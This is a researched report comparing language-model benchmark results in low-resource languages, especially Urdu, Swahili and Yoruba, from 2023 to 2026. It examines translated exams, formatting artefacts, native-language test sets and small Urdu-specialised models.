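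The advantage of English was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. It might be larger still in languages that the models could barely write, because Dobler and colleagues left out model-language pairs in which the model almost never used the language to begin with. They did not test Urdu, and the largest models they tested had 8 billion parameters.

The strongest models now do well when they reason in the user's language. For *DeepSEA*, Han, Mishra and colleagues (2026) had professionals translate tests into Southeast Asian languages and told models to reason in each question's language. On school mathematics, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 99.2% in English and 96.4% in eight low-resource languages, including Burmese, Khmer and Lao. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, fell from 93.2% to 36.2%. In the same study, models generally did better when they reasoned in English, especially on questions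 in low-resource languages.

However, English may not be the best choice for every question. *x1*, a 2026 project, trained models to choose which language to reason in. It reports that these models used the language of the question more often where the original models had done badly, including in Bengali and Swahili and on some questions about culture. A model may recall local knowledge more easily in the local language, though this result doesn't show that English would have been worse in each case.

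Besides accuracy, the language of reasoning matters because people can't check reasoning they can't read. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) treats reasoning in English as a defect for Greek users. Training may reduce the drop in performance from avoiding English. In tests of moral reasoning, *MET* (2026) found that using only prompts to make a model reason in the user's language lowered scores by 2.17 points on average, while adding training produced a gain of 2.02 points. Differences this small need to be confirmed with repeated runs, since accuracy in the Greek experiments varied by 7.7 points between training runs with identical settings.

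## What have later models changed?

Later models raised scores in almost every language tested, and by late 2026 the strongest ones had nearly closed the gap with English on translated multiple-choice exams. Some languages caught up later than others. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 did far better than GPT-3.5 in Swahili but hardly better than guessing in Hausa and Yoruba, where scores rose sharply only with GPT-4o in 2024. On a harder exam in 2025, the best Urdu score was less than 5 points below the best English one, while Yoruba and Wolof were still more than 20 points behind. Smaller and cheaper models remain much weaker in low-resource languages than in English.

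### GPT-4 and the translated exam

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, two weeks after gpt-3.5-turbo. To test it in other languages, the company used Microsoft's Azure Translate to translate MMLU, the exam with questions in 57 subjects, into 26 languages. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored higher in 24 of these languages, including Latvian, Welsh and Swahili, than the best earlier language models had scored in English. Those models were GPT-3.5, which scored 70.0%, and Google's Chinchilla and PaLM.

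Beating GPT-3.5's English score doesn't show how large the gap between languages was in GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in English, so it could beat GPT-3.5's English score in another language and still score 16 points lower than it did in English. Welsh speakers could now get better exam answers than English speakers had got from GPT-3.5, but English speakers were using GPT-4 by then too.

For its o1 models in 2024, OpenAI switched from machine translations of the exam to translations by professional translators. These covered 14 languages, including Yoruba but not Urdu, which had been one of the original 26.

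### GPT-4 on the older tests

Ahuja and colleagues ran GPT-4 on the same tests as gpt-3.5-turbo, with the same prompts. The table gives averages over all the languages in each test. The last column shows TULRv6, a Microsoft model fine-tuned on English examples of each task.

| Test | Measure | gpt-3.5-turbo | GPT-4 | TULRv6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (XNLI) | Accuracy | 62.1 | 75.4 | 88.8 |
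| Paraphrases (PAWS-X) | Accuracy | 70.0 | 73.0 | 93.2 |
| Cause and effect (XCOPA) | Accuracy | 79.1 | 89.7 | 82.2 |
| Story endings (XStoryCloze) | Accuracy | 87.7 | 96.5 | Not tested |
| Reading (XQuAD) | F1 | 60.4 | 68.3 | 86.0 |
| Reading (TyDiQA) | F1 | 60.1 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| Finding names (PAN-X) | F1 | 40.3 | 55.5 | 84.7 |
| Part-of-speech tagging (UDPOS) | F1 | 60.2 | 66.6 | 83.0 |

GPT-4 improved on every test, but the fine-tuned model still beat it on all but one of the tests both models took. To save money, Ahuja and colleagues reused the prompts they had chosen for gpt-3.5-turbo, so GPT-4 might have done better with prompts chosen for it.

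Nearly all of the 8.8-point gain in average accuracy on the story-ending test must have come from languages other than English, because gpt-3.5-turbo already scored 96.8% in English and had almost no room to improve. In Burmese, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 77.6%. Since guessing gives 50%, that is a rise from 14% to 55% of the way from chance to a perfect score.

Translating text into English also helped GPT-4 less than it helped gpt-3.5-turbo. On the two tests where Ahuja and colleagues tried it, translation raised gpt-3.5-turbo's average score, but GPT-4 often did as well or better with the original text, except in low-resource languages such as Burmese.

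### Five African languages

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes it as equal to its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, on English text and code, and significantly better on text in other languages. If so, the gap between English and other languages must have narrowed.

OpenAI worked with outside researchers and speakers of Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba to test models in those languages. One test was a translation of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with about 500 questions per language. The prompts included no solved examples.

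| Language | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Gap with English for the three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 80.3 | 89.7 | 94.8 | |
| Swahili | 62.1 | 83.5 | 86.5 | 18.2 → 6.2 → 8.3 |
| Hausa | 26.1 | 28.8 | 75.4 | 54.2 → 60.9 → 19.4 |
| Northern Sotho | 26.9 | 30.0 | 70.0 | 53.4 → 59.7 → 24.8 |
| Yoruba | 27.3 | 31.7 | 65.8 | 53.0 → 58.0 → 29.0 |
| Amharic | 6.1 | 27.4 | 71.4 | 74.2 → 62.3 → 23.4 |

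The text accompanying these results describes the rise from 6.1% to 71.4% as Hausa's, apparently by mistake. The table lists both numbers under Amharic, and OpenAI also reports a gap of roughly 54 points between English and Hausa for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which fits a Hausa score of 26.1%, not 6.1%.

Nearly all ARC questions have four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored only 6.1% in Amharic, probably because of invalid outputs. A model that understood no Amharic but always picked one of the options would have scored about 19 points higher. So up to 19 of the 65 points that GPT-4o gained over GPT-3.5 Turbo in Amharic could have come from giving answers in the right format.

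In Hausa, Northern Sotho and Yoruba, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored about the same as guessing, and GPT-4 did only slightly better. The gap with English widened with GPT-4 because the English score rose by 9 points and the others by 3 to 4. Most of the improvement came with GPT-4o.

The jump may still overstate how much better GPT-4o was at Hausa than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In early 2023, ChatGPT could sort Hausa news headlines by topic with an F1 of 77.9, which required some ability to read the language. Ojo and Ogueji included solved examples in that prompt, while OpenAI's test had none. With only a question and four options to go on, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 may have scored below their actual ability in Hausa.

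Even after the jump, GPT-4o (2024) scored 75.4% on science questions in Hausa, below the 80.3% that GPT-3.5 Turbo (2023) had scored in English.

The results were less encouraging on a translation of TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. GPT-4o scored 81.4% in English and 51.1% in Yoruba, compared with 53.6% and 28.3% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The gap between English and Yoruba therefore grew from 25.3 points to 30.3, and the gap for Swahili grew from 13.6 to 17.0. In the other three languages, the gap shrank by about 2 points. OpenAI wrote that GPT-4o had narrowed the gap in all five languages on both tests, but on TruthfulQA this is true only in comparison with GPT-4, which had larger gaps than GPT-4o.

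OpenAI's partners worked with fluent speakers of Amharic, Hausa and Yoruba to write a new reading test called Uhura-Eval. In Hausa, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 32.3% and GPT-4o scored 59.4%.

GPT-4o mini, the cheaper version, scored less than a point below GPT-4o on the science questions in English, but 17 points below it in Hausa and 33 points below it in Northern Sotho. A developer who compared them only in English would have seen little reason to pay for GPT-4o.

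### A harder exam in 29 languages

By 2025, the strongest models scored so well on MMLU that their results hardly differed. *MMLU-ProX* (Xuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses a harder version of the exam, with the same 11,829 questions in 29 languages, including Urdu. Most questions have ten options, so guessing scores about 10%. The prompts contained five solved examples and asked for step-by-step reasoning.

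The table gives accuracy for six of the 15 models in their main comparison. GPT-4.1 is from OpenAI, R1 from DeepSeek, and Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba. Phi-4 is a small model from Microsoft.

| Language | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3-235B (reasoning on) | Gemma 3 27B | Phi-4 14B | Aya 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79.8 | 79.5 | 80.7 | 66.5 | 71.5 | 40.8 |
| Hindi | 74.5 | 77.5 | 78.7 | 58.4 | 47.8 | 27.7 |
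| Urdu | 68.3 | 76.2 | 76.1 | 56.7 | 41.8 | 20.9 |
| Telugu | 65.9 | 71.9 | 77.9 | 55.9 | 24.1 | 7.2 |
| Swahili | 71.9 | 75.0 | 70.8 | 52.8 | 35.2 | 9.0 |
| Zulu | 65.0 | 67.3 | 46.4 | 40.7 | 11.5 | 14.5 |
| Yoruba | 53.4 | 57.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 | 23.1 | 3.9 |
| Wolof | 43.2 | 58.6 | 36.9 | 8.8 | 8.1 | 1.5 |

On a test of thousands of hard exam questions, DeepSeek-R1 scored only 3.3 points lower in Urdu than in English, and Qwen3 scored 4.6 points lower. ChatGPT's gap on XNLI had been 26.5 points. The two tests are too different to compare the gaps directly, but a model that often misread Urdu could not have come so close to its English score on the exam questions.

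The gap between English and Urdu scores varied widely by model. It was 11.5 points for GPT-4.1 and 29.7 for Phi-4. Phi-4 scored higher than Gemma 3 in English but 15 points lower in Urdu.

GPT-4o scored almost the same in Urdu (59.6%) as in English (59.9%), but the English score probably reflects a problem with the prompt or with extracting the answers. The model also scored 70.6% in Serbian, 70.4% in Vietnamese and 45.8% in Japanese, and a model that answers exam questions that well in Serbian should not do 11 points worse in English.

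Formatting problems still make weak models look worse at low-resource languages than they are, as they did for GPT-3.5. InternLM3, a small Chinese model, scored 28.9% in Serbian but 0.0% in Czech, where guessing would have given about 10%. Including or omitting solved examples changed a smaller Qwen3 model's score by 25 points in Wolof but only 4 in English.

Translation quality may also have affected the results. Xuan and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet translate the questions, then criticize and revise its translations, which OpenAI models checked. Native speakers rated samples in 15 of the languages, and accuracy scores averaged 4.70 out of 5 in Chinese, 4.14 in Wolof and 4.06 in Yoruba. Translation mistakes may therefore explain a little of the gap in the African languages. The translations could also have helped the models, since Singh and colleagues found that some models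 handled machine-translated Yoruba better than Yoruba written by people. Neither effect is likely to account for more than 20 points.

### The models of late 2026

Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for programmers who use its Claude models, has the most detailed current figures from a developer. It covers the same 14 languages as OpenAI's human-translated exam and gives each model's *Global MMLU* scores as percentages of its English score. An earlier version of the page gave similar percentages for five older Claude models on OpenAI's translations. The table compares the four lowest-resource languages.

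| Language | Older Claude models | Haiku 5.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 80.1–96.7% | 96.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.4% |
| Bengali | 72.9–95.2% | 95.4% | 97.2% | 98.6% | 99.2% |
| Swahili | 64.7–89.5% | 94.0% | 96.9% | 98.3% | 99.2% |
| Yoruba | 46.1–78.9% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.5% |

Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest of these, had almost no gap left in any of the 14 languages. Haiku 5.5, the smallest and cheapest, did better in Yoruba than any of the older models but still scored 13% lower than in English.

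These percentages understate how badly the older models did, because guessing alone would earn 25% on the exam. A model that scored 75% in English and 46.1% of that in Yoruba would score 34.6% in Yoruba. That is 9.6 points above guessing, about a fifth of its 50-point margin in English.

For Fable 5.2, the remaining differences are too small to interpret. Anthropic left out up to 1.7% of questions because the model did not answer them or its safety filters blocked them, and the Yoruba shortfall is only 1.5%. All the models ran at the highest effort setting, which lets them reason at length before answering. Someone who uses a faster setting in Yoruba may get worse results.

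A multiple-choice exam only requires the model to pick an option, so a score of 99% doesn't measure how natural its Swahili sounds. The questions also have MMLU's bias towards Western topics.

OpenAI has published less about its newest models. When it released GPT-5 in 2025, it described the model's multilingual performance as generally on par with earlier models. MultiLingual's *GPT-5* reports that the version that reasons before answering was marginally better than o3, an earlier reasoning model, in Hindi, Bengali, Swahili and Yoruba, and slightly worse in French, German, Spanish, Italian and Arabic. The version that answers directly was slightly worse than o3 in every language.

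*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch page for its September 2026 model, has benchmark tables covering computer use, coding, mathematics, health and security, but they include no multilingual test. OpenAI published the page in Swahili, among other languages.

Anthropic first included tests of the gap between English and low-resource languages in its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.6. In independent mathematics tests, Han and colleagues found only a small gap for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash in Southeast Asian languages.

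Urdu is not one of the 14 languages in OpenAI's and Anthropic's comparisons, although it has more speakers than several that are, including Italian and Korean. Fable 5.2's results in Hindi and Bengali make a large gap in Urdu unlikely, but a good Hindi score doesn't guarantee a good Urdu score because the two languages use different scripts. Evidence on how well current models handle Urdu has to come from other researchers.

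### Open models

Many of the models in *MMLU-ProX* are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, had the highest average of the 15 models over all 29 languages (75.5%, compared with 72.7% for the commercial GPT-4.1) and the best scores in Swahili, Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof. A university in Dakar or Lahore could run R1 itself if it had the expensive hardware that a model of that size needs.

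Google's smaller open models have improved quickly. Google reports that the largest Gemma 4 model, with 31 billion parameters, averages 88.4% on the human-translated MMLU, compared with 70.7% for Gemma 3 27B. The two models are close in size, so size can't explain most of the improvement. Google trained Gemma 4 on text in more than 140 languages but lists only about 35 as supported without further training.

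Some projects focus mainly on languages other than English. The best known is Aya, a family of open models from the Canadian company Cohere. On the exam in *MMLU-ProX*, the 32-billion-parameter Aya model scored 40.8% in English and 36.6% in Arabic, a gap of 4.2 points. Phi-4's gap between the two languages was 14.7 points. But Phi-4, with fewer than half as many parameters, still scored 20 points higher than Aya in Arabic because it did much better on the exam overall. Aya also did worse than random guessing in Telugu, Swahili, Yoruba and Wolof.

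BLOOMZ had shown a similar weakness in 2023. About 60% of its base model's pretraining text was in languages other than English, compared with about 7% for GPT-3. Yet BLOOMZ averaged only 54.2% on XNLI and 60.4% on XCOPA, well below gpt-3.5-turbo. Training on a balanced mixture of languages can make a model's performance more even across languages but still leave it poor overall. A user who needs correct answers in Arabic may be better off with a strong general model, even if its performance varies more between languages.

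### What the developers changed

Developers have trained models on more languages, enlarged their tokenizers' vocabularies and taught them to reason before answering, but they rarely publish enough detail to show how much each change helped. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, describes the training data only as "diverse datasets". Open models allow some better comparisons.

Microsoft's Phi-4 scored higher on *MMLU-ProX* than the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 in English (71.5% to 68.6%), but 11 points lower in Hindi (47.8% to 58.8%). Phi-4 also has 14 billion parameters, so size can't explain the difference. The most likely reason is that Alibaba trained Qwen3 on text in 119 languages and dialects, though the two companies' methods differed in many other ways.

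Developers can also add synthetic data, which is text written by other models. In principle, this could make up for a shortage of Urdu or Yoruba text on the web, but the new model may learn the old one's mistakes. None of the results here isolates the effect of synthetic data.

The effect of reasoning is easier to measure, because users can switch it on and off in Qwen3-235B without changing the model. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 allow a looser comparison, because they share pretraining but DeepSeek then trained R1 to reason at length. The table shows the gaps with English on *MMLU-ProX*.

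| Language | DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | Qwen3-235B, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 9.3 → 3.3 | 4.8 → 4.6 |
| Swahili | 16.2 → 4.5 | 17.2 → 9.9 |
| Zulu | 25.9 → 12.2 | 27.3 → 34.3 |
| Yoruba | 31.9 → 22.5 | 33.3 → 31.4 |
| Wolof | 32.3 → 20.9 | 46.9 → 43.8 |

R1 had much smaller gaps with English than V3 in all five languages, while its English score was almost the same. Qwen3's results were mixed. Reasoning raised its Urdu score by 7.4 points and its English score by 7.2, so the gap barely changed. In Zulu, reasoning added almost nothing and the gap grew. Reasoning can't do much for a question the model has misread, so it may help most in languages such as Swahili, which models already read fairly well. R1's larger gains could also have come from other differences in how DeepSeek trained R1 and V3.

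Model size matters most in the languages with the least text. Moving from the 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3 to the 32-billion version raised the score on exam questions from 59.2% to 71.8% in English, from 47.1% to 62.4% in Hindi, and from 5.6% to 26.1% in Wolof. In Zulu, the versions with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters all scored below the 10% expected from guessing, and the largest reached only 17.9%. People with slow or expensive internet connections most need models small enough to run on a phone or an ordinary laptop, but in 2025 those models were still close to useless for exam questions in Zulu.

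## How well do models handle Urdu, from 2023 to 2026?

The strongest models of 2026 can answer most Pakistani school exam questions in Urdu. In a study from May 2024, gpt-3.5-turbo did worse than smaller, specially trained models on nearly every Urdu task. By June 2026, the best of 30 models correctly answered 90% of 26,389 Urdu exam questions, including 98% of those on science and mathematics. Urdu literature was harder for every strong model, and small models built for Urdu did badly on the exam overall.

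### GPT-3.5 and programs trained for one task

Tahir, Shams and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Pre-trained Large Language Models’ Potential Across Urdu NLP tasks*, tested gpt-3.5-turbo on 14 Urdu tasks. They gave it no solved examples and compared it with the best published program for each dataset. Some of those programs used much older methods, such as decision trees, but their developers had trained them on labelled Urdu examples of the task. The table gives some of the results as macro-averaged F1 scores out of 100.

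| Task | gpt-3.5-turbo | Best trained program |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting news by topic | 87 | 70 |
| Spotting threats | 49 | 54 |
| Finding names | 55 | 77 |
| Spotting fake news | 55 | 93 |
| Working out the purpose of a web search | 30 | 90 |
| Spotting abusive language | 23 | 88 |
| Spotting cyberbullying | 19 | 84 |

According to the study's abstract, the trained programs did better on every task, but the results include two exceptions. The model gpt-3.5-turbo was 17 points better at sorting news, and a small version of Llama 2 was slightly better at summarizing. Summarizing here meant picking out the most important sentences, so a model could do well by copying Urdu it could not have written.

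Some of gpt-3.5-turbo's scores are so low that a weak grasp of Urdu is unlikely to be the only cause. On a test with two equally common labels, giving every text the same label earns a macro-averaged F1 of 33. gpt-3.5-turbo scored 31 for detecting propaganda and 23 for detecting abusive language. Tahir and colleagues found that models often added or left out words in their answers, or used labels that were not on the list, such as "entertainment" instead of "showbiz" for news. They cleaned up the replies before scoring them, but mismatches still lowered the scores.

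gpt-3.5-turbo also did badly at translating the Quran and the Bible, with BLEU scores of 3.8 and 6.0. A system trained on such texts scored 13.2 and 14.0. Religious translations have distinctive wording, though, so a clear modern translation could get a low BLEU score.

### When human judges disagreed with the scores

*Generalists vs. Specialists* (Arif, Azeemi and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4-Turbo on 14 Urdu tasks with fine-tuned versions of XLM-R, mT5 and Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta. Most tasks had up to 1,000 test items, and GPT-4-Turbo's prompt included up to six solved examples.

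A fine-tuned model scored highest on all seven tasks that involved choosing a label. The gap between the best F1 scores was small for sentiment (95.3 to 94.9) and abusive language (about 2 points), but much larger for sarcasm (84.4 to 69.2) and recognizing names (90.9 to 64.0). Even with no examples, GPT-4-Turbo scored 86.3 on abusive language, compared with gpt-3.5-turbo's 23 in the earlier study. The test data differed, but a jump that large also suggests that the older score reflected labels and formatting more than the model's ability in Urdu.

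The results for writing tasks depended on whether the scoring was human or automatic. Two native Urdu speakers ranked the outputs of four models on 50 items per task, without knowing which model had produced each output. They could rank several outputs as tied for first. The table compares GPT-4-Turbo with the fine-tuned model that had the best automatic score on each task.

| Task | Automatic score, GPT-4-Turbo | Automatic score, fine-tuned | First places from the two judges, GPT-4-Turbo | First places from the two judges, fine-tuned |
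|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 23.4 | 31.0 | 41 and 34 | 4 and 11 |
| Paraphrasing | 4.0 | 12.0 | 42 and 39 | 4 and 3 |
| Writing Urdu in another alphabet | 32.4 | 40.2 | 40 and 38 | 13 and 21 |
| English to Urdu | 12.6 | 18.4 | 46 and 46 | 7 and 10 |
| Urdu to English | 19.2 | 29.2 | 40 and 45 | 18 and 15 |

The fine-tuned models had higher automatic scores on all five tasks, but both judges preferred GPT-4-Turbo on every one. The automatic scores reward overlap with a reference text. The fine-tuned models had learned the wording of such references, including any flaws, from thousands of examples, while GPT-4-Turbo had seen at most six. Arif and colleagues blame the references, because many Urdu datasets are translated from English and contain unnatural or faulty text.

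Other mismatches were unrelated to translation. A sentence can have many good paraphrases, but the reference contains only one. When writing Urdu in Latin letters, GPT-4-Turbo often differed from the reference on short words such as "aik" (one). People also spell this word "ek", so many of these mismatches may not have been mistakes.

Fifty items per task is a small sample, but the human judges agreed fairly well and their preference for GPT-4-Turbo was strong. It was strongest on the general-assistant task, where both judges ranked GPT-4-Turbo first 49 times out of 50. The fine-tuned models had learned that task from instructions translated from English. Language models were poor substitutes for the human judges. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the two judges' rankings of English-to-Urdu translations agreed at 0.73. Adding GPT-4-Turbo's rankings lowered that to 0.59,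 and adding Llama 3's lowered it to 0.39.

The disagreement doesn't undermine the results for choosing labels, because each item has one expected answer. In 2024, a small fine-tuned model was probably better for filtering sarcastic Urdu posts, while GPT-4-Turbo was better for writing an Urdu summary or letter.

### Grammar

Adeeba, Dillon and colleagues (2025), in *UrBLiMP*, tested grammar without asking models to write anything. They collected 5,696 pairs of Urdu sentences that differ in one detail, such as a verb ending, so that one sentence is grammatical and the other is not. For each sentence of n tokens, they calculated the model's perplexity, which measures how unexpected the sentence is to the model:

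perplexity = (p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁ … xₙ₋₁))^(−1/n)

A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence a lower perplexity than the ungrammatical one. Random guessing would score 50%. The test doesn't use labels or a reply format, so neither can introduce errors. The method needs access to a model's probabilities, and all 20 models in the study were open.

Llama 3 70B had the highest average, 94.7%, while native speakers chose the intended sentence 96.1% of the time. Gemma 3 12B, with 92.7%, was among the best models, whose scores were too close to rank reliably. So by 2025, open models far smaller than GPT-3 could recognize most basic Urdu grammar.

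The models had more trouble when related words were far apart. An Urdu verb often has to match the gender of its subject, and the verb usually comes last. In a sentence about a female teacher who would sit on a chair and sleep after teaching a lesson, most of the models preferred the version with the wrong verb ending. On subject-verb agreement, Llama 3 70B scored 87.1%, compared with 94.9% for Gemma 3 27B and 95.7% for people.

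Additional training to follow instructions seemed to weaken the models' grammar. The version of Gemma 3 12B with that training scored 85.9%, nearly 7 points below the version without it. Most people use models trained to follow instructions, so the highest scores may slightly overstate how well the models they use handle grammar. The scores also measure how well models recognize correct sentences, which is easier than writing a page of them.

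### Questions about Pakistani society

*UrBLiMP* has no matching English items. *PakBBQ* (Hashmat, Mirza and Raza, 2025) asks the same questions in English and Urdu, though it was designed mainly to measure stereotyping. The model reads a short passage that mentions people from different groups, then must answer a question about them or say that the answer is unknown. Some versions of the passage contain the answer. In the others, a model that names someone is relying on an assumption.

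| Model | English | Urdu | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 84% | 81% | 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 82% | 75% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82% | 75% | 7 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 80% | 72% | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85% | 67% | 18 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 88% | 69% | 19 |

Hashmat and colleagues describe the gap as 7 to 17 points, but in their results table it ranges from 3 to 19. They made the Urdu version with Google Translate and acknowledge that translation problems could explain some of the difference. The other two translation systems they tried were worse, and sometimes translated "dark-skinned" with the Urdu word for "darkness".

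The gap between English and Urdu came from the questions adapted from an American test. On those that needed only translation, the six models averaged 89% in English and 75% in Urdu. Hashmat and colleagues also wrote new questions about Pakistani sects, regions and social customs, and on these the models averaged 59% in both languages. The models therefore probably struggled with the new questions more because they were about Pakistani society, or because of how the team wrote them, than because they were in Urdu. The "English" version of some new questions, on polite and informal speech, was really Urdu in Latin letters, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

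### Translated reasoning problems

For *UrduBench* (Shafique, Mehboob and colleagues, 2026), a team at the company Traversaal.ai translated four English tests of mathematics, science and common sense into Urdu. Four systems translated each item, GPT-5.1 chose or combined the best versions, and native speakers reviewed the result. The team translated each question together with its answer options, because options translated separately often didn't fit the question's grammar.

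Among the 23 open models tested, which had up to about 14 billion parameters, Gemma 3 12B had the best average, 59.4%. It solved 80.8% of the school mathematics problems and 70.0% of a set of harder ones. On the commonsense questions, Falcon-H1 7B did best, with 59.3%. ChatGPT scored 34.7% in Urdu on a similar translated test in 2023, so a small model that anyone can download may now do better than ChatGPT did then. The translations and scoring methods differ too much to say by how much.

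Some of the multiple-choice scores seem implausibly low. Gemma 2 9B solved 73.6% of the school mathematics problems, which it could hardly have done without understanding the Urdu, but it answered only 25.3% of the commonsense questions correctly, compared with the 20% expected from guessing. No model scored above 37.4% on the science questions. The scoring may have understated what the models knew.

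### Exam questions first written in Urdu

*UrduMMLU* (Tabassum, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) avoids most translation problems by taking its questions from Pakistani exam papers and exam-preparation websites. Its 26,389 multiple-choice questions cover 26 subjects, from physics to Urdu poetry, at the level of the last four years of school. Each question has four options, so guessing would score 25%.

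The websites supplied answers for 13,630 questions. The other 12,759 came from exam papers without answer keys, so two Urdu speakers, who could look facts up online, answered each one independently. Tabassum and colleagues kept a question only if both chose the same answer and neither was unsure or reported a problem. Excluding the unsure and problem cases, the pairs agreed 90% of the time, or about 87% after correcting for agreement by chance.

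The team tested 30 models without solved examples. The table gives some of the results with instructions in Urdu.

| Model | All questions | Science and mathematics | Humanities | Urdu literature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 90.5 | 97.8 | 85.5 | 80.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.8 | 97.1 | 74.6 | 64.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.3 | 97.4 | 74.3 | 65.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.1 | 96.3 | 72.9 | 62.1 |
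| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open) | 81.3 | 97.4 | 67.3 | 54.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 76.5 | 93.9 | 63.4 | 51.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (open) | 43.9 | 46.5 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

A model has to understand Urdu well to get 97% of these science questions right. But the questions are fairly easy, and only 16 of the 5,113 on science and mathematics come from the last two years of school. Tabassum and colleagues also compared nine subjects with the Urdu questions in MMLU-ProX, the translated exam from 2025. On average, the five models they tested did better on the Pakistani questions. Gemma 4 31B scored 93.6% on the Pakistani mathematics questions and 68.3% on the translated ones, even after the team cut the translated ones to four options. The two sets contain different questions, so this doesn't show that models handle natural Urdu better than translated Urdu.

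About half of the questions were also on public websites with their answers, so contamination may have raised some scores.

Tabassum and colleagues tested each model with instructions in both Urdu and English. Among models that nearly always answered in the required format, the choice of language usually changed the score by less than a point, though GPT-5.4 scored 3.4 points higher with Urdu instructions. In 2023, translating the instructions into Urdu had cut ChatGPT's Urdu score on XNLI from 43.7% to 6.3%. Better models are probably one reason for the change, but the newer test was also more forgiving. Models had to give a letter from A to D and copy the text of that option, but the program scored only the letter, and the labels for the two lines stayed in English.

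The old problem still affected weak models. Given instructions in Urdu, BLOOMZ-3B gave no usable answer in 74% of its replies and scored 7.4% overall. It was right in 28.7% of the replies that the program could read, about the same as guessing.

This exam can't measure the gap between Urdu and English, because the questions stayed in Urdu under both kinds of instruction. The science questions could easily be translated, but many of the questions on Urdu grammar and poetry would make no sense in English. The best evidence on that gap is still the translated exam, on which DeepSeek-R1 scored only 3.3 points lower in Urdu than in English.

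The results are also somewhat out of date, because newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, have appeared since the study. Many of the commercial models in the study were also their developers' cheaper versions at the time.

### Why the humanities scores were lower

GPT-5.4 scored 23 points lower in the humanities than in science and mathematics. Much of that gap came from Urdu literature, which made up 5,859 of the 10,982 humanities questions. Without literature, its humanities score would have been about 84% and the gap 13 points. It did well in some local subjects, scoring 91.5% in Islamic studies and 90.7% in Pakistan studies. It scored about 80% in Urdu grammar and Urdu language.

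The obvious explanation is that models have read little about Urdu literature. A model can learn chemistry from English text, but much of what Pakistani pupils learn about Urdu poets appears mainly in Urdu. Tabassum and colleagues caution, however, that their study can't separate this explanation from two others, harder questions and faulty answer keys.

The literature questions may be harder. Naming the author of a minor poem requires knowing a more obscure fact than most basic physics exam questions do. Models might also do worse on English literature than on physics if the questions were this obscure, but the study has no English exam to check this.

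Wrong answer keys probably explain only part of the difference. Gemini 3.5 Flash's answers matched the key on 81% of the literature questions. If they matched only where the key was correct, at most 19% of the keys could be wrong. GPT-5.4's answers differed from the key on 34% of the questions, so many of them must have been real mistakes. This reasoning would fail if Gemini had learned wrong answers from the same websites.

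No model scored above 60% in what the exam calls psychometrics, which includes analogies, number series and logical patterns. Tabassum and colleagues take this as evidence that models still struggle with reasoning in Urdu, but faulty or ambiguous questions seem at least as likely an explanation. GPT-5.4 scored only 40.0% in psychometrics but 99.2% in mathematics, and a model that good at school mathematics should be able to continue most number series. On current affairs, where the best score was 78%, some answers in the key may also have gone out of date.

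### Alif, Qalb and Buraq

Some developers have tried to improve on general models by training smaller ones further on Urdu, including Alif and Qalb, which have 8 billion parameters each. On the exam by Tabassum and colleagues, Alif scored 28.6% and Qalb 31.5% with Urdu instructions, and both scored just under 35% with English ones. Llama 3.1 8B, the general model from which Traversaal.ai built Alif, scored about 44% with instructions in either language.

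Invalid outputs explain only a little of this. With Urdu instructions, about 12% of each model's replies contained no usable answer. For example, Qalb replied to one mathematics question with a request to rephrase it, and Alif sometimes repeated its instructions. If those replies had been as accurate as the rest, Alif would have scored about 33% and Qalb about 36%. Alif and Qalb had no advantage in Urdu literature either. Ministral 3 8B, a general model of the same size, scored 39.4% there, compared with 31.2% for Qalb and 27.2% for Alif.

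The extra Urdu may have helped Alif with grammar, which takes less text to learn than facts do. In the test by Adeeba and colleagues, Alif scored 93.3%, compared with 90.7% for Llama 3 8B, which is closely related to the model Alif was built on.

Alif also seems to have lost some of the abilities of Llama 3.1 8B, the model it was built from. In tests by Shafique and colleagues, Alif solved 30.4% of the school mathematics problems and Llama solved 62.8%, although the two scored almost the same on commonsense questions. Further training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which may have happened here. The result is more convincing because Shafique and colleagues work for the company that developed Alif and had no obvious reason to make it look bad.

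These two models suggest that a small model needs more than additional Urdu text to match a good general one, though two are too few to show that Urdu specialists can't work. The fine-tuned models that beat GPT-4-Turbo in 2024 differed in that each was trained on labelled examples of a single task. Someone who wants to run a general Urdu assistant on their own computers would probably do better with a larger multilingual model such as Gemma 4 31B, if they have the hardware.

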